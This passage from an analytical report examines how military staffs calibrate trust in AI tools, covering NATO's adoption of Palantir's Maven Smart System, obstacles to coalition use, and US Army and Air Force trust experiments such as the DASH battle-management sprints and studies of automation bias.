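A civilian test in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that warnings are enough to change people's trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that estimates a user's trust and an AI system's trustworthiness on the same scale from 0 to 1, and responds when they diverge. A fixed warning made no difference to users' trust in 21 of the 26 steps where they trusted the system too much, and in 26 of the 38 where they trusted it too little. Explanations narrowed the gap in one of four steps where users trusted the system too much, but four steps are too few to say much about their effect. The software also could not tell whether the system was failing or the user had typed a poor request. A fixed warning is cruder than one that responds to each image, so the test does not refute the alliance's proposal.

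The proposal may also suit classifiers better than newer systems. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that judging trust by reliability works for software that identifies vehicles, because people can in principle verify the result and retrain the model. It says generative AI for intelligence analysis and planning poses a different challenge. If a language model summarises forty reports and drafts a plan, there may be no single label to check, and several plans might be reasonable.

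### Maven Smart System in NATO

On 25 March 2025, NATO finalised its purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, says that the purchase took six months and that Allied Command Operations expected to start using the system within 30 days.

Maven grew out of American software that scanned surveillance video for targets. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains that the system now gathers classified and public data into one searchable database. A staff officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an opponent or social-media reports of unrest without searching several incompatible databases. The system also includes large language models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System,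 and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations of the US version in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

NATO says its version of the Maven Smart System can work with any AI model and already supports models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached this status on 22 June and has full accreditation for NATO's classified network. Being able to change models avoids dependence on one supplier, but each change, like a software update, can outdate what staff have learned about the system's errors.

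Maven had more than 10,000 users by mid-2026, according to *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an interview with the team that runs it from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Everyone in Allied Command Operations can use Maven, and NATO plans to extend it to the rest of the organisation.

NATO trains staff in short courses, often before an exercise. In August 2025, more than 100 people attended a course on the Maven Smart System at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs NATO's largest exercises. The course had one version for general users and another for developers (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). In January 2026, a course for the Italian-led headquarters of NATO's rapid reaction force ended a week after the headquarters' next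 big exercise had entered its deployment phase, judging by the dates in its own account (NRDC-ITA, 2026). It is unclear from either account whether the courses taught people when Maven is likely to be wrong.

### What officials said and what anyone measured

In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (November 2026), Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said that admirals, generals and air marshals supported the system. He said the resistance came from the "frozen middle", officers of his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. David called their thinking dangerous but understandable.

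David's remarks describe officers who avoid using Maven, but don't show whether they are wrong to do so. Some may be keeping to old habits. Others may have seen Maven make an error, or may prefer a slide because they know which colleague checked it. If NATO treats them all as resistant to change, it could miss their reports of real faults. David did not discuss the opposite risk, that enthusiastic users might accept too much of Maven's output.

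That risk may grow as the system spreads. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told AFCEA that machines must talk directly to each other and that people can get involved only when they have to, while keeping enough influence to change the outcome of a losing fight. People who rarely step in learn little about a machine's limits, so Tate and Cooke wanted crews to take manual control at times in peacetime.

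Officials make strong claims for Maven's speed, but the published figures mostly measure adoption and output. In June 2026 David said that 15 systems were connected to Maven and that users had built fewer than 50 new applications (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) repeat an American figure that 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The figure does not include an error rate. If each of the 2,000 had ten hours per target, each of the 20 would have six minutes.

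None of these accounts reports how often Maven was wrong, how often allied users overrode it or how far they trusted it. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, on US experiments that included British and Canadian operators, says that trust rose with experience but supports this with quotations. The most specific plans for measurement concern NATO's exercise writers, who use Maven to draft storylines and suggest how the opposing side might respond. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) lists possible measures, including the time needed to write a scenario, the delay in responding to players, staff workload and the share of material that planners reuse. Experts will also judge whether the events and the opponent's moves are credible, which checks quality but not users' trust.

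Exercises would be a good place to measure calibration. In October 2025, about 7,000 people took part in Steadfast Duel, where Maven was the main platform for directing the simulated fighting, according to NCIA (2025). The organisers of a simulation know where every unit is, so they can score each of Maven's answers, which is seldom possible in war. They could also plant 40 false reports and count how many the staff accept. If the staff accepted 12, the true acceptance rate would probably be between about 18% and 45%, a rough estimate but far better than an impression. The organisers would also have to count how often staff accepted correct reports, as in the US Army's transparency experiment.

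If Maven also writes the exercise, its correct predictions there may be misleading. Suppose its language model always predicts that an enemy will move its artillery at night, when real enemies sometimes move it by day. It might script an opponent that moves only at night, and then predict that opponent correctly for the staff. The staff would gain confidence in Maven even though the same error had shaped both the script and the predictions. Human planners edit the scripts, which should help, but an exercise meant to test trust in Maven would need an opponent that Maven had no part in designing.

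### Obstacles that better software cannot remove

*Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the main obstacles to using AI in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, who wrote it, looked at four uses: building a shared picture of the battlefield, supporting decisions on targets, speeding up decisions on which secrets to share, and translating between languages. They saw real advantages in each, and used Maven as their main example. But allies restrict what they share, follow different technical and security standards, and sometimes distrust both their partners and the technology.

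These restrictions can affect the shared picture more than the accuracy of the software does. If one ally's sensors supply 30% of the aircraft tracks in an area and its government withholds them, the map will omit those aircraft even if the software handles the rest perfectly. An officer who has learned only how accurate the software is will trust the map too much. The officer would also need to know that a contribution is missing, but the withholding government may want to keep that secret too.

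In targeting, national rules can hide information from the people who need it. Nations attach restrictions, called caveats, to what they share, and the CSET report describes staffs tracking them in "enormous spreadsheets". Lubecke told AFCEA that Maven can enforce these caveats automatically. If a nation marks an image "not for targeting", a tag keeps it out of the targeting software, so nobody can use it there by mistake. This gives the nation good reason to trust Maven with its images. But if the image shows families sheltering beside a proposed target, the tag would also hide them from the targeting officer. The officer could better judge how far to trust the software if the screen showed that restricted material existed for the area and named someone to ask.

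Software that helps decide which secrets to release can share something it shouldn't or withhold something it should have shared. Officers will probably hear about a wrongful release, but an ally who never received a warning may not find out that the software held it back. A record of complaints would therefore undercount wrongly withheld documents and make the software look too reliable, so the staff would have to sample withheld documents to find those errors.

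Translation poses a similar problem, because the people who need it most cannot check it. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in past coalitions, according to CSET. A bilingual officer could check a sample of translated orders, focusing on numbers, place names and the word "not".

The report also found that NATO moved unusually fast. Security accreditation can take 18 months on US networks, but NATO's Maven received its first approval in six months and full approval in a year. Accreditation shows only that the system met NATO's security requirements, but staff who hear that it is "fully accredited" could easily become more confident that its summaries and target recommendations are accurate. The first of the report's four recommendations is to "build and calibrate confidence" in these systems, and building confidence would be easier than calibrating it.

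### Should Europe have its own military AI?

Some of the distrust among allies concerns the AI's supplier. According to the CSET report, deals with American technology companies have caused political backlash in allied countries, and recent US government action against the AI company Anthropic has made worries about American suppliers worse. In June 2026 the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. That month France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, questioned whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". The French Army also has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*.

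In late November, the Tallinn research centre ICDS (2026) argued that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially the most advanced models, without the US. Europeans had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the US, would stay within the principles that allies were coming to share. The researchers think the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and now puts speed first. They want European countries to deploy military AI faster and more coherently, and to develop an entire European AI industry to support it.

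David answers such concerns by saying that NATO owns its data, runs Maven on its own servers and controls every update. These are important safeguards against a supplier reading secrets or changing the software unannounced, but an officer still would not know what a model learned during training, which is what the analyst in the camouflage example did not know. In Lee and See's terms, people base trust partly on a system's purpose and process. If allies accepted American systems partly because they believed the developers followed shared principles, a change in those principles is a reason to reconsider their trust, even if the software performs as before. Testing the software again would be a sensible response.

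European systems might help if their makers let allied governments inspect the training data and test results, but European makers won't necessarily do so. To an Estonian officer, a French model is still another country's model. More national systems would also give staff more to learn. If five allies each brought their own, the officer who needed 125 checks to learn one system's limits would need 625 to learn all five. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that whoever defines the common standards for connecting allied systems will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

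Separate systems do have one advantage for calibration, because staff can compare their answers. Suppose Maven and Arcadia each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make unrelated errors. They would agree on 82% of questions and be right almost 99% of the time when they agreed, so the staff could concentrate on the other 18%. But their errors could be related, because both systems may draw on the same allied sensors and Maven already supports a French company's models. If they made exactly the same errors, they would always agree and still be wrong 10% of the time.

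## How the allied work differs from US service programmes

Much of the AI that allied staffs use comes from the United States, and so does much of the research on trusting it. The US Army and Air Force run trust programmes with soldiers, students, pilots and the officers who direct air battles. To some extent, US researchers run experiments on crews to improve performance, while allied researchers ask experts about command systems and worry about human authority. However, several of the best-documented studies on each side do not fit this pattern.

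### Soldiers and robotic combat vehicles

In 2020 a US Army platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested armed robotic vehicles in live firing. Eight soldiers drove the robots and fired their guns from inside a modified armoured vehicle, which four others operated. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) compared the robot crews' scores with questionnaires, audio recordings and discussions held afterwards.

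Each of the four robot crews had seven engagements and needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each. The three more experienced crews qualified in 20 of their 21 engagements, and the newest crew in three of seven. Trust was low despite these scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' drivers rated them 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability, while the gunners rated them 3.50 and 2.00. Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training, so the engagement scores mostly reflect what they could do without the autonomy.

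Low trust may have been justified, since safety rules limited the robots' speed in autonomous mode, the displays had technical faults, and much of the equipment was still in development. As at Jervis Bay, the researchers could not tell whether the system was unreliable or its users had not yet learned to use it. Comparing manual and autonomous driving on the same course would have helped. The averages also come from few answers, since the drivers' figures are consistent with seven ratings and the gunners' with six.

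The gunners thought the robots' self-driving was poor, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect the gunners got this view from the drivers beside them. A commander who hears about a system only from the staff will likewise pick up the staff's errors of judgement along with their experience.

The Army has also looked for ways to track trust without interrupting people to ask about it. In a gunnery simulation at West Point, the US military academy, researchers recorded participants on video and audio, measured their heart rate and skin response with a wrist monitor, and collected questionnaires. The Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) announced the work but gave no trust scores to support its title.

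*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes HAT3, the software this research led to. Its first version offers about 40 questionnaires and tracks who talks to whom, and the wider design adds measures of eye movements, facial expressions, breathing and heart rate. Intended users include vehicle commanders, commanding officers and researchers. A commander sees each person's trust as a colour, with green for high trust and red for low.

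That display would show a crew in green even if they accepted everything from a failing system. Neubauer and colleagues recognised this problem and expected that a later version, which would advise when to intervene, might have to use red for trust that is too high as well as too low. The software would also need an independent estimate of how reliable the machine was at that moment, which the toolkit cannot supply because its measures all describe the people.

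In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and an Army weapons laboratory is developing standards for it to test whether soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons is calibrated. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues) reports that the laboratory collected measures from more than 80 soldiers. Researchers there filmed soldiers using real systems in a live exercise, then reproduced the terrain, controllers and systems in a virtual environment where they could run an experiment. This is a good way to combine the realism of an exercise with the control of a laboratory, and the NATO groups have produced nothing comparable.

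The laboratory also asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its report (Mezzacappa, 2025, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*). The soldiers were asked about people, four-legged robots and vehicles as targets, at each stage from detection to attack. Their answers could help designers set thresholds, but only if the system's confidence is accurate. If software is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a soldier who requires 90% confidence will still act on three wrong reports in ten.

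### Students, drones and a simulated dogfight

The US Air Force funds university research on trust through its Office of Scientific Research, which has a programme called Trust and Influence. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports on one of the office's grants, which ran from December 2015 to May 2019 at George Mason University. In the first experiment, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. The students could accept a label or spend up to 2.5 seconds looking at the photograph.

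All four drones were always right for half of the students, but for the rest, one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half of each group learned the drones' accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every answer. The uninformed students trusted all four drones about equally, even when one was faulty. The informed students trusted the faulty drone much less than the other three.

The difference matters because checking photographs takes time. If each of the four drones labels ten vehicles, the faulty one makes three errors and the others make none. A student who checks all ten of the faulty drone's photographs will catch all three errors, while one who spreads ten checks evenly over the four drones will catch fewer than one on average.

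Students who had one faulty drone, and had been told that their other three were never wrong, still trusted those three less and checked them more often than students whose drones were all perfect, according to the fuller analysis reproduced by de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*. Similarly, in a headquarters with ten AI tools from five allies, one bad tool could lead staff to waste time checking the nine good ones.

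De Visser and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Air Force Academy, also describe measuring electrical activity in the brains of people watching an algorithm. The signals differed depending on whether the algorithm was reliable. Such measurements might one day reveal doubts an operator has not voiced. But the signals are responses to errors people can see, and commanders often cannot see errors when they happen.

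SoarTech, a contractor, made the most ambitious American attempt to measure and adjust a pilot's trust from moment to moment, using a virtual-reality cockpit. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), by Glenn Taylor (not the Robert Taylor who worked on PACT), describes the work. Software flew the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot did other tasks and could take over at any time. SoarTech planned to estimate the pilot's trust from heart rate, eye movements and takeovers, estimate the software's chance of winning, and change the display when the two did not match.

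The project drew on a rule by the Japanese researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, which compares the software's actual chance of success, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance. Suppose the pilot would win 60% of fights and the software 50%. A pilot who thinks the software would win 70% trusts it too much, because he would let it fly when he should fly himself. A pilot who thinks it would win 55% also overestimates it, but he would still take over, so the error doesn't count as overtrust under the rule. This is more useful than aiming for perfect agreement between trust and reliability, because the pilot is warned only when misplaced trust would lead to a worse decision.

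The pilots found it useful to see whether the software thought it was attacking or defending. The scheme depends on an estimated chance of winning, which was hard to compute and would have to be reliable to be useful. The software also reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than anyone could follow, so the designers had to slow the display down. Canada's flight tests, by contrast, used a real aircraft, but the crew estimated trust only afterwards.

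### The DASH experiments

The American work closest to a headquarters setting is a series of two-week Air Force events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, companies and a military team write software for a specific part of an air battle manager's job. Battle managers then work through simulated combat with and without the software, a comparison that the allied trials at Jervis Bay and on the Intelligent Ship did not include.

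| Event | Task for the software | Reported result | Allied role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible against a target | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Canadian battle managers took part |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon | Answers in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options, errors on a par with people's | None reported |
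| DASH 3, 2025 | Plan a full course of action | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes by hand | Canadian and British operators took part |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks, linked | One crew did five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one | Four allied nations observed |

In DASH 1, the crews first worked by hand and then used the software on similar scenarios (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*), so they had more practice when they used the software. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could account for some of the gain.

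*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Anyone trying to read all of one company's solutions in that hour would have had at most 0.6 seconds for each. The operators depended on the software's ranking, so they needed to trust the top few entries the right amount. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that some tools explained their rankings, which gave the battle managers more confidence. The tools also sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised this above 90%. An explanation that raised confidence equally before and after that correction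 would not have helped operators match their trust to the tool's reliability.

In DASH 3, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made alone, according to the US Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing. This compares the best machine results with typical human work, so it probably overstates the advantage of an average tool. But if the figures held in combat, disuse would be the more harmful mistake. A crew that replaced one machine plan in ten with its own, without knowing which were bad, would lower its share of viable plans from 97% to about 92%.

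The evidence on trust itself consists of operators' remarks. One lieutenant began as a sceptic and came to trust a tool whose plans she described as "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been well calibrated, since she treated the plans as a starting point. But de Visser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's trust in a robot grew with experience even though it made many mistakes. That trust grew over two weeks therefore shows little unless someone also records whether operators became better at rejecting bad plans. Air Force researchers collected data on workload and teaming at DASH 2, and could perhaps find out from their logs whether operators improved in this way.

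### The Navy and two air-defence disasters

The US Navy has a much thinner public record on trust than the other two services. Among American work, the explanation software at Jervis Bay, which Australians and Americans wrote together, comes closest to showing where a machine's recommendation came from. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) is the best starting point for naval experience. It is a study of people's tendency to defer to machines that compares Army and Navy air-defence incidents.

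In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* believed that an approaching aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's own system showed it climbing. They shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Kahn and colleagues recommend better training, design and procedures. Any of these would have to teach crews which outputs to doubt, because a general instruction to trust automation more might have prevented only the first shootdown, and one to trust it less only the second.

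### Five points of comparison

| | Typical American study | Typical allied study | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Robot crews at Fort Carson | Officers commanding Dstl's Intelligent Ship | DASH studies battle managers, and Canada's flight tests studied pilots |
| Method | 161 students in four controlled conditions | Seven experts rating Allied IMPACT | MASH used operators as expert evaluators, and Britain's Cognitive Cockpit monitored pilots' bodies by 2001 |
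| Aim | Speed and valid options in DASH | HFM-330's conditions for human control | American soldiers asked for kill switches, and the Intelligent Ship aimed at better decisions |
| Coalition use | Allied operators join American experiments | Analysts depend on a partner's AI | A British and American alliance produced the main proposal for that situation |
| Path into rules | Purchasing requirements and test standards | Directives and principles | HFM-330 also drafted requirements for contracts |

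Allied and US programmes studied different systems until about 2025, but DASH has removed much of that difference. The remaining difference is that the DASH sprints end before the commander's decision. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind them, says that a battle manager prepares options for a general, who has the authority to choose. The general would see a short list that software generated and a battle manager approved. No one has published a measurement of how far generals trust such lists. The allied work has the same gap, since even the Intelligent Ship's commanding officer was played by a military adviser in a simulation.

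The difference in method has lasted longer. American laboratories more often vary one thing at a time and record what people do as well as what they think. Shaw used this method to show that one bad drone lowers trust in three good ones, which a panel of seven experts could not have established. But the students in that experiment had no military experience, and an experienced officer can spot a fault that no experiment was designed to find. American researchers use expert opinion too. Huang, Cooke and colleagues proposed team measures for robotic vehicles in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2020 report for the Army Research Laboratory. They drew on interviews with two majors because no experienced crews were available.

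Research aims affect how people use the time a machine saves. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that a captain's crew needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task before MASH. With the software, the crew did five or six in that time, or about ten minutes each. It could instead have done two tasks in the hour, at half an hour each, and had much more time to find errors. The Air Force counts the extra tasks as the benefit. Researchers in HFM-330's tradition would first ask whether ten minutes is enough for an informed choice, and nobody at DASH appears to have set a minimum time.

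US policy also requires human judgement over the use of force, and Ohlund says that people still make the final decisions. When the Army's weapons laboratory asked soldiers what they wanted from autonomous weapons, they favoured manual controls, emergency stops and a say over lethal force, provided that it was not burdensome. One soldier advised the engineers to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The American programmes include these wishes as design preferences, while the NATO groups tried to define the conditions under which people have real control.

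Allied and US researchers study different questions about coalition use. DASH 1 and DASH 3 showed that Canadian and British operators can work with Americans on the same tools, and the Air Force keeps the events unclassified partly so that allies can attend. But at these sprints the developers sit close by and can answer questions or correct the software the same day. An officer in a coalition headquarters who receives a label from a partner's classifier has nobody to ask. Operators' trust at the Las Vegas sprints may therefore be a poor guide to trust in that headquarters. Allied participation has also varied. Four nations only observed MASH, and Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, mentions no allied operators at the latest sprint.

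American findings can reach equipment faster. Officers told DefenseScoop that the sprints' results would become requirements that the Air Force could use when buying software, and the developers of the latest sprint's software framework intend to move successful tools to classified networks. Such a requirement can change a product within months, whereas the British directive applies to every project but leaves many of the standards to the team. However, the American requirements tend to cover what the experiments measured. A contract can easily require software to produce plans in under a minute that are valid 90% of the time, but it can specify how often crews must reject bad plans only if the sprints measure that as well.

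The Pentagon's trust centre is meant to fill some of that gap with testing standards. The Army's weapons laboratory also plans to comply with the human readiness levels in the annual US defence authorisation act. No Southsea contribution got beyond level 5 on this kind of scale. Doctrine is moving more slowly. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is a different goal from calibration, because a force could become comfortable with the agents by using them often without learning when they fail.

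### How separate are the two bodies of work?

Many of the studies could count as either American or allied work. An American chaired HFM-247, and the US services supplied the core of Allied IMPACT, the team-structure experiment at Southsea and the transparency model that NATO and Australian researchers discussed. A joint British and American alliance proposed rapid calibration. Counting all of these as American leaves little controlled experimental work on trust among the allied studies, while counting them as allied makes the difference in method much smaller.

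Some of the difference therefore comes from funding. A NATO task group has to draw on studies that its members already fund, while an American agency can fund a single university for three and a half years to study one question. TNO's triage study suggests that Dutch or Canadian researchers might well have produced the same kind of experiments with the same funding.

The comparison also depends on what has been published. The US military puts many of its technical reports online, including Shaw's, which appeared more than three years after the grant ended. Dstl's public accounts of the Intelligent Ship leave out the trust scores. Public information on the US experiments is also limited. DASH is known mainly through press releases and interviews, and the organisers of MASH were still analysing the data two months afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple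 AI tools*. Unpublished British scores or American logs could change any of the five comparisons, especially the one on method.

### Do people in different countries defer differently?

The research programmes might also differ because Americans and Europeans respond differently to a machine's advice. If Americans were readier to follow it, the US services would have reason to worry about over-reliance and allied ones about disuse. The largest relevant experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave an identification task in a national security setting to nationally representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had help from a human or an AI decision aid, and the researchers varied how competent they said it was.

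Knowledge of AI mattered most. People with the least experience of it were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. They also found effects from task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be.

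Differences in education and experience with AI could make two countries' results differ even if nationality had no effect. Suppose that people follow a wrong recommendation 40% of the time if they know nothing about AI, 60% if they know a little and 50% if they know a lot. If these groups make up 50%, 40% and 10% of adults in one country, the average there is 49%. If they make up 20%, 40% and 40% in another, the average is 52%, and the three-point gap comes entirely from education and experience. With about 1,000 people per country, the experiment could reliably detect differences between two countries only if they were larger than about six points.

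A short introductory course could take officers from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which people in this experiment relied on it too much. The courses on Maven that NATO runs before exercises may carry this risk unless they also teach where the system fails.

Even this lesson is uncertain, because civilians answering a survey are weak evidence about military staffs. Survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong, so they are hardly trusting the aid in Lee and See's sense. They also decide alone, while a staff officer has colleagues to consult, a commander to satisfy and a career to protect. Officers train for years in procedures that tell them when to question a report, and the armed forces' selection and promotion of people make them unlike the general public. Officers could therefore defer to the aid less than civilians do, because they have learned to check,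 or more, because they are used to accepting reports through official channels.

DASH could provide better evidence, since British, Canadian and American operators used the same tools at the same event. The organisers could plant bad recommendations and count how many each nation's operators accepted. To reliably detect a gap of 15 percentage points between two nations, they would need about 175 independent decisions from each. One operator's decisions resemble each other, so the organisers could not rely on many decisions from a few people and would need operators from several units in each country.
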